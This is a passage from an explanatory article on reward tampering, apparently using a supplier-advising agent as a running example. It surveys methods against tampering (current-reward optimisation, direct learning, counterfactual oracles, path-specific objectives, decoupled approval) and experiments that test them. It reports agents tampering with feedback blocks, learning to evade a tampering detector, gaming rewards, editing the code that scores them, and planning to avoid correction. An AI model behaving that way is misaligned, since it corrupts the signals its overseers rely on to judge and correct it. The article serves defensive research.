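The agent imagines where each plan would lead and scores every imagined state with Fₖ, the function it has now. Suppose the user has already corrected the rule, so a diamond is worth +1 and a rock −1:

| Plan | Ordinary objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock tile, then collect everything | 3 | −1 |

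The agent can still flip the tile, but today's rule gives it no credit for doing so.

This result depends on three assumptions:

- The agent can ask the current reward function to score a state that it has only imagined.
- The reward function scores rocks and diamonds, not the settings of future reward functions. A rule that paid the agent for a tile reading +1 would bring the incentive back.
- The reward function does not itself affect the rest of the world. If a supplier gave better terms to buyers whose advisers ignored lateness, the adviser could get better terms by changing its own rule.

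To satisfy the first assumption, an agent has to consult the rule itself rather than learn to predict rewards from experience. An agent that has wandered over the tiles and seen its reward jump will learn to predict another jump, and may plan for it.

### Planning for later changes, or ignoring them

At the next step, the agent will choose actions using whatever reward function it has then, and those actions may undo its current plan. Designers can design the agent to account for this or to ignore it.

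Before the correction, the gridworld's rule still rewards rocks. An agent that plans for changes can predict that it would stop collecting rocks after passing the user. That would score worse under the current rule, so the agent walks around the user. In a variant where an expert and a fool chase the agent to give it feedback, it runs from both. If the fool catches it and changes its rule, it keeps running from the expert but no longer from the fool.

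An agent that ignores changes to its rule picks each action as if its current rule would also guide all later ones, so it neither avoids the user nor looks for them. If the shortest route to a rock passes the user, it takes that route, gets corrected, and collects diamonds from then on. It will also walk over a value tile in its way, even though this reverses its later behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues see advantages in both designs when the reward function is already right, because an agent that plans for changes also guards against accidents and intruders. While people are still teaching the reward function, they clearly prefer the agent that ignores changes. Its main weakness is that it may do things nobody can undo. It might start a diamond-making machine that cannot be switched off, even if it predicts that the user will want no more than a million diamonds. Similarly, an adviser could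 sign a ten-year contract that it expects the manager to regret by day 30.

The choice of learning algorithm may unintentionally determine whether an agent ignores changes or plans for them. Q-learning values each action as if the best actions will follow, so an agent trained with it may naturally ignore changes. SARSA, a related algorithm, learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so an agent trained with it may naturally plan for them.

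### What a fixed rule does with day 30

Suppose the company uses the manager's written rule, 8 points minus half a point for each late order. The adviser applies it to the deliveries it predicts from each supplier. If the manager's standards change on day 30, the new ones apply only to later decisions. The delivery records still improve the adviser's next predictions.

The rule does not protect the facts it uses, so an adviser that keeps the log can still gain by backdating late orders. Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's remedy of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. In the gridworld, an agent that tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gains nothing. Likewise, an adviser planning to backdate six orders still expects six late deliveries. To use this remedy, the company would have to locate the adviser's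 beliefs about deliveries inside a neural network and separate them from its beliefs about what the log will show, which is much harder than asking the warehouse for a count.

Fixing the standards early can also preserve bad ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this reward lock-in. In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who initially rates this at −100 but would rate it at +100 once he believed them. A system that maximises the ratings he gives over time accepts the initial loss and converts him. A system that uses his initial standards leaves him alone if he didn't believe the theories when it measured those standards, but keeps showing them to him if he did.

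Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an agent serving people whose preferences change. Each objective either risked unwanted influence on those people or made the agent so cautious that it would often do nothing. This problem matters less for a supplier contract, because the manager can review the rule between purchases.

### A test with learning agents

Researchers discussed current-reward-function optimisation for years before anyone made it work with standard deep reinforcement learning. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, did so by checking suspicious experiences before the agent learns from them. When an observed reward differs enough from the prediction of the agent's learned reward model, the program:

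1. trains one copy of the agent with the new experience and another without it;
2. runs both copies and scores their behaviour with the reward model and value estimates the agent has now;
3. keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well.

Their version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Agents trained the ordinary way learned to exploit it. Agents trained with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, both here and in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks.

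The check was often unnecessary, because freezing the reward model after initial training and learning only from its scores matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including rocks and diamonds. Freezing failed badly in a gridworld with a sometimes absent supervisor, where the frozen model misjudged the true reward. In the remaining task, the comparison was unfair because the check there also relied on an accurate model of the world.

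Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimate of each copy's true return is off by at most ε, accepting an experience can leave the copy trained on it at most 2ε worse than the other. Accurate estimates require initial training on data without any tampering. In one gridworld, 300 steps of this initial training were enough in every run, but without it the checked agent did no better than an ordinary one. On the robot tasks, the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

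For the adviser, a day-30 rating of 9 would trigger the check if the model had predicted a 5. The program would discard a rating won by flattery if learning from it led to behaviour that the current model scores lower. But it might also discard a rating from a manager who had good reasons for changing the standards, since the current model would score the newly preferred behaviour lower too.

### Treating feedback as evidence

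Direct learning lets late feedback change the agent's goal without letting the agent choose the change. It treats the intended reward function, F*, as a hidden fact about the user, and the feedback D as evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, in state S,

P(F* given D and S) is proportional to P(D given F* and S) × P(F*)

The agent then maximises the reward it expects under F*. Flipping a tile does not change what the user wants, so the agent gains nothing from doing so. The agent does have a reason to visit the user, because the user's answer helps it decide what to collect.

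Another variant of the gridworld again has one diamond and two rocks. A rock and a diamond are each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the user. The expert knows the true values, while the fool always says that both are good.

| Whom the agent asks | Expected reward if it believes every answer | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fool | 3 | 0 |

An agent that believes every answer it receives will ask the fool. A direct-learning agent that knows the fool always says the same thing will ask the expert instead, because it would learn nothing from the fool's answer.

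The agent knows this only because the designer supplied the likelihood, P(D given F* and S), which is the probability of each piece of feedback in each situation. The agent cannot learn the likelihood from its records because it never observes F*. If the designer assumes the fool is as reliable as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

The adviser's designer has the same problem with day 30. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 50% chance that the company minds late deliveries, and the manager gives an unpunctual supplier an 8. After honest reports, the chance of an 8 might be 20% if the company minds and 80% if it doesn't, so the adviser should lower its estimate to 20%. If the reports hid the late orders, the chance of an 8 might be 90% whether or not the company minds, so the adviser should stay at 50%. If the designer uses the honest-report figures even when the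 reports hid late orders, the adviser will become confident that lateness doesn't matter, although the rating is no evidence of that.

#### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Direct learning meets this definition. As a formula, for a history h of actions and observations and possible worlds μ,

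P(F given h) = Σ P(F given μ) × P(μ given h)

The agent's actions can affect which evidence it sees, but not the link between a world and its reward function.

They also define a weaker condition, unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions cannot change the average reward function it expects to have. This condition does not prevent tampering. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point for winning. Before the coin lands, it may swap the rewards so that it earns the point for losing. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

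Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for a company that expects to correct its likelihood later. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to the likelihood when it plans, so that it has no reason to resist them.

### Predicting what the user would have said

Counterfactual scoring uses the feedback that the user would have given if the agent had behaved differently. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise the reward that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on.

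To apply this, the designer chooses a safe policy, a fixed way of behaving that would not distort the feedback. The agent uses everything it sees to predict the feedback that the safe policy would have received, and derives a reward function from that prediction. It then uses that function to score its own plans. In the gridworld with the expert and the fool, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can meet only the expert. The agent may talk to both, but only the expert's answer affects its reward function.

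The designer's choice of safe policy determines which corrections count. In the original gridworld, a policy that takes the agent past the user and avoids the tiles leads to the corrected rule. With a policy that never takes it past the user, the agent keeps collecting rocks even after the user has told it to stop.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where an agent asks its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor. A banker earns 10 for collecting the money, a doctor earns 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and each move subtracts 0.1. An ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, because the safe policy walks to her. The table shows true rewards, treating the mother's answer as correct.

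| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, both agents have already learned from training what the mother will say, but the ordinary agent must visit her before her answer counts. In the second, the ordinary agent avoids both parents because it still gets half credit for the money without an answer. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer. When the parents always agree, both agents earn 5.2.

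The adviser's safe policy could be a program that sends the manager true delivery dates without comment. On day 30, the manager gives a real rating of 8 after a month of slanted reports. The company uses this rating only to improve its model of the manager, then predicts how the manager would have rated the same deliveries after plain reports. It uses those predictions to set a penalty for each late order, and applies that penalty to the warehouse's count of late orders.

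The prediction needs a causal model of the manager, which may be wrong. The company could test the model by sending plain reports for a few randomly chosen purchases and comparing the ratings with the predictions. The part that turns feedback into a reward function has less to do than in direct learning, because it receives only feedback that the safe policy would have produced and can use it as is.

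### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a question-answering system, or oracle, that has no incentive to influence people through its answers. Rarely, and at random, an automated system hides the oracle's answer from everyone and scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a score of 0 and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

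reward = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². For a hidden answer, which cannot affect F,

average of −(F − o)² = −(variance of F) − (average of F − o)²

The oracle can change only the last term, so its best answer is the average outcome in a world where nobody reads that answer.

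In the experiment, the oracle was a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle published a prediction of 6. The error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because the oracle had learned to predict what companies would earn if it published nothing.

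The company could ask such an oracle how many of a supplier's 20 orders will arrive on time. The day-30 count would then score only forecasts that nobody had read. This works only if the company still buys from that supplier when the machine hides the forecast, and if the warehouse does the counting. The company also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

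The oracle learns slowly because, with one purchase a day and a 1% chance of hiding the forecast, it gets about four scored forecasts a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go unread only in the oracle's planning model.

### Counting only the permitted paths

The manager's opinion is both hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call such a part of the world delicate. They score an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part:

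path-specific score of action a = return if the agent takes a, with the delicate part as a default action would have left it

In the rocks and diamonds example, the delicate part is the reward function. Holding it at its present setting gives current-reward-function optimisation, while holding it where a safe policy would have left it gives counterfactual scoring. Decoupled approval can also be treated as a special case, in which the default is a second draw from the agent's own policy. If the designer can't simulate a default policy, they can instead use a rule for how the delicate part usually changes.

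Suppose the adviser's rating is 8, minus half a point for each late order, plus 3 if slanted reports have put the manager in a good mood. Supplier A will deliver six orders late and supplier B will deliver four late. By default, the reports are plain and the mood adds 0.

| Choice | Ordinary rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| A, plain reports | 5 | 5 |
| A, slanted reports | 8 | 5 |
| B, plain reports | 6 | 6 |
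| B, slanted reports | 9 | 6 |

The adviser still has a reason to choose B, but no reason to slant its reports.

The designer should hold fixed only the way the delivery log records deliveries, so that B's better record still counts. If the delicate part includes the log's contents too, the score uses the log that the default action would have produced, and choosing B no longer earns anything.

The day-30 rating needs similar care because the mood used in the score must not depend on what the adviser did, even indirectly. If the company estimates the default mood from the rating of 8, the slanted reports affect the estimate, and the adviser again has an incentive to slant them.

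When a task has more than one step, a designer generally cannot measure a path-specific effect by experiment without further assumptions. A late delivery lowers the score directly, but it also gives the adviser something to explain away, so the same event lies on both a permitted and a forbidden path. The designer therefore needs either a simulator or an assumption about how the two effects combine.

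An agent with no reason to change the manager's mood may still change it. In the table, slanted and plain reports score the same, so the adviser might slant them out of habit. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They illustrate the problem with the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues built. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests drifted even under random recommendations, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

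### What the designer has to estimate

Each method moves some of the manager's work to the designer, whose mistakes then affect the score. The table lists a symptom that could reveal such a mistake in the adviser's case.

| Method | Use of day-30 information | What the designer supplies | Symptom of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function | Ignored when scoring the day-0 choice | A rule that is already good, and predictions of deliveries | The adviser follows the rule while the manager complains about something it omits |
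| Direct learning | Used as evidence | The probability of each rating after honest and slanted reports | The adviser grows confident about what the company wants, then barely reacts to corrections |
| Counterfactual reward function | Replaced by a prediction for plain reports | A safe policy and a causal model of the manager | Ratings after real plain reports differ from the predictions |
| Counterfactual oracle | Used only if nobody read the forecast | A precise question and an independent count | Hidden forecasts keep missing the warehouse's count |
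| Path-specific objective | Used only for effects on permitted paths | The delicate variables, a default and a causal model | The manager's opinion drifts although the adviser gains nothing from it |

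## Testing whether a training scheme rewards tampering

These methods all depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, for example that the causal model of the manager is correct, or that influence raises every rating equally. Before relying on a scheme, a company can use it to train an agent that has a real chance to tamper, and measure whether the agent learns to do so.

### The procedure

For the adviser, the test could use simulated purchases, with a language model playing the manager:

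1. Keep a record of true feedback that the adviser cannot reach. A second copy of the manager reads accurate delivery records instead of the adviser's reports and rates the same recommendation. Training never uses this rating.
2. Leave the feedback used for training where the adviser's ordinary work can disturb it. The adviser writes the reports and keeps the log, as it would in the real job.
3. Check the measurements with two scripted advisers. One backdates every late order, and the test is useless if its observed ratings don't rise above the true ones. The other is always honest, and any gap it produces is accidental.
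4. Train until the behaviour stops changing, because an agent may discover tampering late.
5. Freeze the adviser, run it on new purchases, and compare the observed ratings, the true ratings and the results of the purchases.
6. Repeat the training from several random starting points, and train other advisers on the true ratings for comparison.

The fifth step needs all three measurements to tell different failures apart.

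| Observed feedback compared with true feedback | True feedback | Task results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much higher | Low | Poor | The agent tampers instead of doing the task |
| Much higher | High | Good | The agent tampers when it gets the chance, or disturbs the scoring by accident |
| About equal | High | Poor | The agent games a bad measure |
| About equal | Low | Poor | The agent hasn't learned the task, so the test is uninformative |
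| About equal | High | Good | The agent doesn't tamper in this setting |

Logs of what the agent touched cannot replace the task results. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a monitoring layer for tests of AI agents, points out that an agent can respect every declared boundary and still exploit a weak success criterion.

Someone should also read a sample of what the agent did. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, one model earned close to the best possible safety score in a gridworld that tests whether agents avoid being shut down, because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

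### REALab

Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples, to test for tampering incentives. REALab has no protected channel for the reward. A program records each score by moving an "offset block", and the agent reads the score as the distance between that block and a "base block". The agent can push, carry or throw both blocks.

Suppose the base block is at position 0 and the program writes a score of 3 by putting the offset block at position 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to 15, it reads a score of 15, but the program corrects the block's position when it writes the next score. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −12, it also reads 15, because the blocks are now 15 apart. Every later score is then 12 points too high, because the program still places the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

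REALab measures tampering as the difference between the score the program wrote and the score the agent read. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell deliberate interference from carelessness, such as knocking a block over while exploring at random. They therefore recommend comparing each agent's corruption and task performance with those of a baseline agent.

When the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to learn that they could tamper, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. Without that change, an absence of tampering would have been very weak evidence that a training scheme was safe. Even with blocks nearby, an agent can collect apples without ever noticing the blocks, whereas the adviser cannot do its job without writing to the manager. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a valid but incomplete test. A company should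 be very wary of a scheme that fails it, but one that passes may still fail in the real world.

### Decoupled approval in REALab

Uesato and colleagues compared decoupled approval with other methods on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

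They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed scores ever differed by more than 10. They used 5,000 episodes to measure the trained agents and averaged each result over two training runs.

| Training | Could the agent disturb its feedback? | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | Yes | 26% | 9.5 |
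| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the importance sampling correction | Yes | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | Yes | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | Yes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | Yes | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on secure rewards | No | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

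#### What myopia and decoupling each contributed

Ordinary training produced 72 percentage points more tampering than the secure baseline. Switching to myopic approval removed most of this excess, leaving 20 points with Q-learning and 12 with the policy gradient. Decoupling reduced it further, to 6 points with Q-learning and zero with the policy gradient.

That first improvement can't all be attributed to myopia, because the researchers also changed the feedback. The approval came from a network that could already do the task, so it gave the agent much better guidance. Separating the two effects would require training another agent on the same approval with a long horizon, which this comparison did not include.

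The agents' behaviour is clearer evidence of what myopia does. Agents with ordinary training went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. Agents trained on approval without decoupling gathered apples and tampered only when their route took them close to a block, because myopic training gave them no reason to seek out a chance to tamper.

Much of this would not have been visible from the returns alone. The two policy-gradient agents earned 13.4 and 13.7, although one tampered three times as often as the other. A company that looked only at how its purchases turned out might see no difference between two such advisers.

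In a second task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling had no visible benefit. Ordinary training led to tampering in 68% of episodes, while every approval method, decoupled or not, led to tampering in 1% to 3%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this result to the approving network, which they had trained to avoid tampering. In Unlock Door, the approving network's feedback didn't take tampering into account. A test of decoupling therefore needs an evaluator whose feedback doesn't depend on whether the agent tampers. Otherwise, the evaluator's disapproval may prevent tampering even without decoupling.

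#### Limits of the evidence

Two training runs per method are very few. For most methods, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the larger differences in the table are probably real. But the rate for ordinary training varied by 20 points across three runs.

All the feedback came from the approving network, which had learned from the true rewards, and not from people. Fatigue, grudges and flattery therefore could not affect it. Most of the agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate.

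REALab's blocks allow only simple kinds of corruption. An agent can shift all its later scores or change the current one, but it cannot make the evaluator favor one kind of action, which is the influence most likely to defeat decoupled approval. However, Uesato and colleagues note that REALab doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption behind their proofs, so decoupled approval can apparently tolerate some violations of it.

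The most important gap in the experiments for the adviser is that feedback always arrived at the next step. They show that decoupling can help when an agent has little time to interfere, but they don't test delays as long as a month.

### Penalising tampering that a detector finds

Another approach is to penalise the agent when a detector finds tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of tampering and normal behaviour. They subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward proportional to the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability rose above 50%.

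The detector looked excellent at first. It caught every episode with tampering by an agent it had not seen before. Adding the penalty to training on secure rewards reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2% and barely changed the return.

But when the agent could disturb its rewards, it learned to evade the detector. It tampered in 84% of episodes and earned a return of 1.2, much like an agent trained without a detector. In 46% of episodes, it tampered and the detector did not end the episode. The detector had learned to recognise how earlier agents tampered, and training then rewarded the new agent for tampering in ways the detector missed.

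This agent took longer to learn to tamper than an agent without a penalty. A company that stopped the test early could have concluded that the penalty worked.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent. If the detector's verdict never enters the reward, training doesn't directly teach the agent to evade it. However, a company that keeps retraining until an agent passes still selects for agents that the detector clears. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs produce an honest adviser, 85 produce one whose tampering the detector catches, and 5 produce one whose tampering it misses. The detector catches 94% of the tampering advisers, but 5 of the 15 advisers that pass are tampering. A company that deploys the first adviser to pass therefore has a one in three chance of deploying one that tampers.

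The company could reduce this risk by reserving a separate check, such as an independent warehouse count, for the adviser it intends to deploy. If that adviser fails the check, the company should change the training scheme instead of choosing another adviser produced by the same scheme.

### What exists for language models

No published experiment appears to train a language model with decoupled approval. The closest work is MONA, in which Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on myopic approval. They cite the decoupled approval paper, but their overseer scores the action the agent took.

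The missing experiment would not be hard to run with simulated users like those in Williams and colleagues' study. The chatbot would write two replies independently and send one, and the user would then rate the other. Researchers could compare this setup with one in which the user rates the reply they received. They could also replace the rated reply with a plain description of it, to see whether reading the reply itself affects the result.

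*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* covers part of the test procedure by comparing language models in gridworlds before and after training. It used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one gridworld, a boat should complete laps of a track. After training, the two largest models instead moved back and forth over a single tile, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, although completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. Before training, all four models scored poorly in the gridworlds and had no such gap between observed and hidden reward. The trained models gamed the reward without tampering with the scoring, but the same comparison would show whether training had taught an agent to tamper.

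In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave language-model agents three machine-learning tasks and let them edit the code that computed their scores. Agents asked only to improve the score altered this code in about half of the episodes. When the researchers scored the work with a clean copy of the code, the edits no longer affected the result, but the median run took about 25% to 31% longer.

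Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control program that made no edits. When nothing was locked, its reported score differed from the trusted one in 11 of 240 episodes. They labelled these cases inconclusive because they found no edits to the scoring code and no access to hidden test data. The adviser's test needs a similar label, since two copies of a manager may give different ratings even when they read the same facts.

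Both models in this study, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, are small and old. The 50% figure also combines two agent designs and may hide a large difference between them. More importantly, the researchers did not train the agents on the scores, so the study measures what agents do when asked to raise a number, not whether a training scheme reinforces tampering. To test for reinforcement, a company has to leave the channel open during the test, even if it plans to lock the channel in deployment.

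### Language models as auditors

A company may want a language model to judge whether a feedback channel is corrupt. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested this with a game in which one of two options earns a point and a reporter announces the result of each choice. After four rounds, the reports may reverse, either because the other option now earns the point or because the reporter has started announcing the opposite of every result. Both changes produce the same reports, so more reports would not help the model tell them apart.

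Nik Khah then gave the models an independent record of one round's actual payoff. If the record matches the report, the reporter is honest, because a reporter that starts lying in this game lies in every later round. The models had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Lying reporter caught | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts unchanged | Honest reporter called a liar, payouts swapped |
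|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93–94% | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 38% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Over 99% | 26% | 48% |

The 38% figure is the strongest evidence that the larger models falsely accuse honest reporters. The model that produced it was right every time in the same situation when the prompt stated the answer, so it understood the question. The other three figures for the two larger models are less reliable under the rules Nik Khah set before the experiment. Irrelevant details, such as which round the record covered, also affected how often the models cleared an honest reporter.

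False accusations matter most when corruption is rare. Suppose 5% of feedback channels are corrupt, and an auditor catches all of them but also wrongly flags 38% of the honest ones. It will flag about 41% of all channels, and only 12% of those will be corrupt. Newer models that can reason before answering may do much better, but a company should still include honest channels when it tests an auditor. For the delivery log, an ordinary program can compare the adviser's dates with the warehouse's, so the company can use the language model mainly for the written reports.

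A correct diagnosis may not change what a model does next. The researchers also asked about a new pair of options, which the reporter had described but the record did not cover. When the Qwen models had correctly identified the reporter as lying, they still relied on its description of the new options more than 80% of the time.

#### Agents that rewrite their own tests

The adviser's channel would be harder to audit if the adviser could also rewrite the software that scores it. Self-improving agents already do something like this when they repeatedly edit their harness (the code that runs the model, gives it tools and scores its work) and keep the versions that perform best. Two lines in an otherwise harmless update could replace the measured accuracy with 100%.

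Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to inspect published runs of five systems. Depending on the system, it flagged at least one suspected case of tampering in 18% to 85% of iterations. Some edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the best agents after 80 to 100 iterations. Such an edit can affect scores long after the agent made it, so an auditor has to examine an agent's whole history, not just its latest update.

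These percentages do not directly measure an incentive to tamper, because Wang and colleagues count an edit as tampering if it breaks a rule of the scoring process, such as keeping accurate records, whether or not it raises the score. Their auditor also makes mistakes. When they planted pairs of similar edits in real updates, one tampering and one harmless, the auditor found 75% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged ordinary harmless edits at the same rate and the errors were independent, a harmless update with ten edits would have a 48% chance of getting at least one flag. The true chance may be lower, because the researchers designed the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering.

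The company could use the same method to test whoever audits the adviser's log. It could plant backdated deliveries alongside genuine corrections, then count how many of each the auditor flags.

### How many clean episodes are enough

An agent that tampers in 1% of episodes will often look clean in a short test. If episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no tampering in n episodes is 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%:

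0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The company therefore needs 299 clean episodes, or 398 if its auditor catches only 75% of tampering. Running 299 purchases one after another, with a 30-day wait for each, would take more than 24 years, so the company has to run them in parallel or simulate them.

This calculation doesn't work if honest agents sometimes disturb the scoring by accident, as they did in 6% of REALab episodes. The company then has to compare two rates, and it would need about 9,500 episodes from each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 7% from 6% at the usual 5% significance level.

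Extra episodes also cannot make up for too few training runs. A thousand clean purchases by one adviser are good evidence about that adviser, but the same scheme might produce a tampering adviser from a different random start. After two clean runs, the company can't rule out with 95% confidence that more than three-quarters of runs would produce a tampering adviser. It needs 14 clean runs to rule out a rate of 20%.

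### The missing experiment: varying the delay

Researchers could test the effect of delay by varying when feedback arrives in an environment like REALab. They might train three kinds of agent at each of five delays (1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 steps): one on ordinary approval, one on decoupled approval, and one on approval it cannot tamper with. The last is a control, because delay can make any task harder to learn. If its performance also falls at 100 steps, tampering isn't the only cause of the other agents' decline.

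The experiment should separate the length of the delay from the number of chances to interfere. In one version, the agent would keep acting near the blocks until the score arrived. In the other, the program would move the agent to an empty room immediately after the action, so that only what it had already done could affect the score. If tampering increased with the delay only in the first version, a company could make long delays safer by limiting what the agent does while it waits.

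The researchers would also need to decide when the evaluator judges the action. If it judges at once and the blocks store the score until the agent reads it, the experiment tests tampering with the feedback channel. If it waits and then judges from what it can see, the agent can also influence the evidence. This second design is closer to the manager's day-30 rating.

The earlier derivation for decoupled approval implies that if interference raises the ratings of all queries equally, decoupled agents should tamper no more often than the secure agents, though they might need more training at 100 steps. More tampering would suggest that the interference favours particular queries. The program must record each query's probability when the agent draws it, or an error in the update could also increase tampering.

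The experiment would need 420 runs to cover five delays, three kinds of agent and two versions, with 14 training runs for each combination. If each run took eight hours, as Uesato and colleagues used for most agents, running them consecutively would take 140 days. Starting with a gridworld would take less compute. A later version could use a simulated manager who rates the adviser on day 1, 10 or 30. The number of reports would stay constant in some runs and increase with the delay in others.
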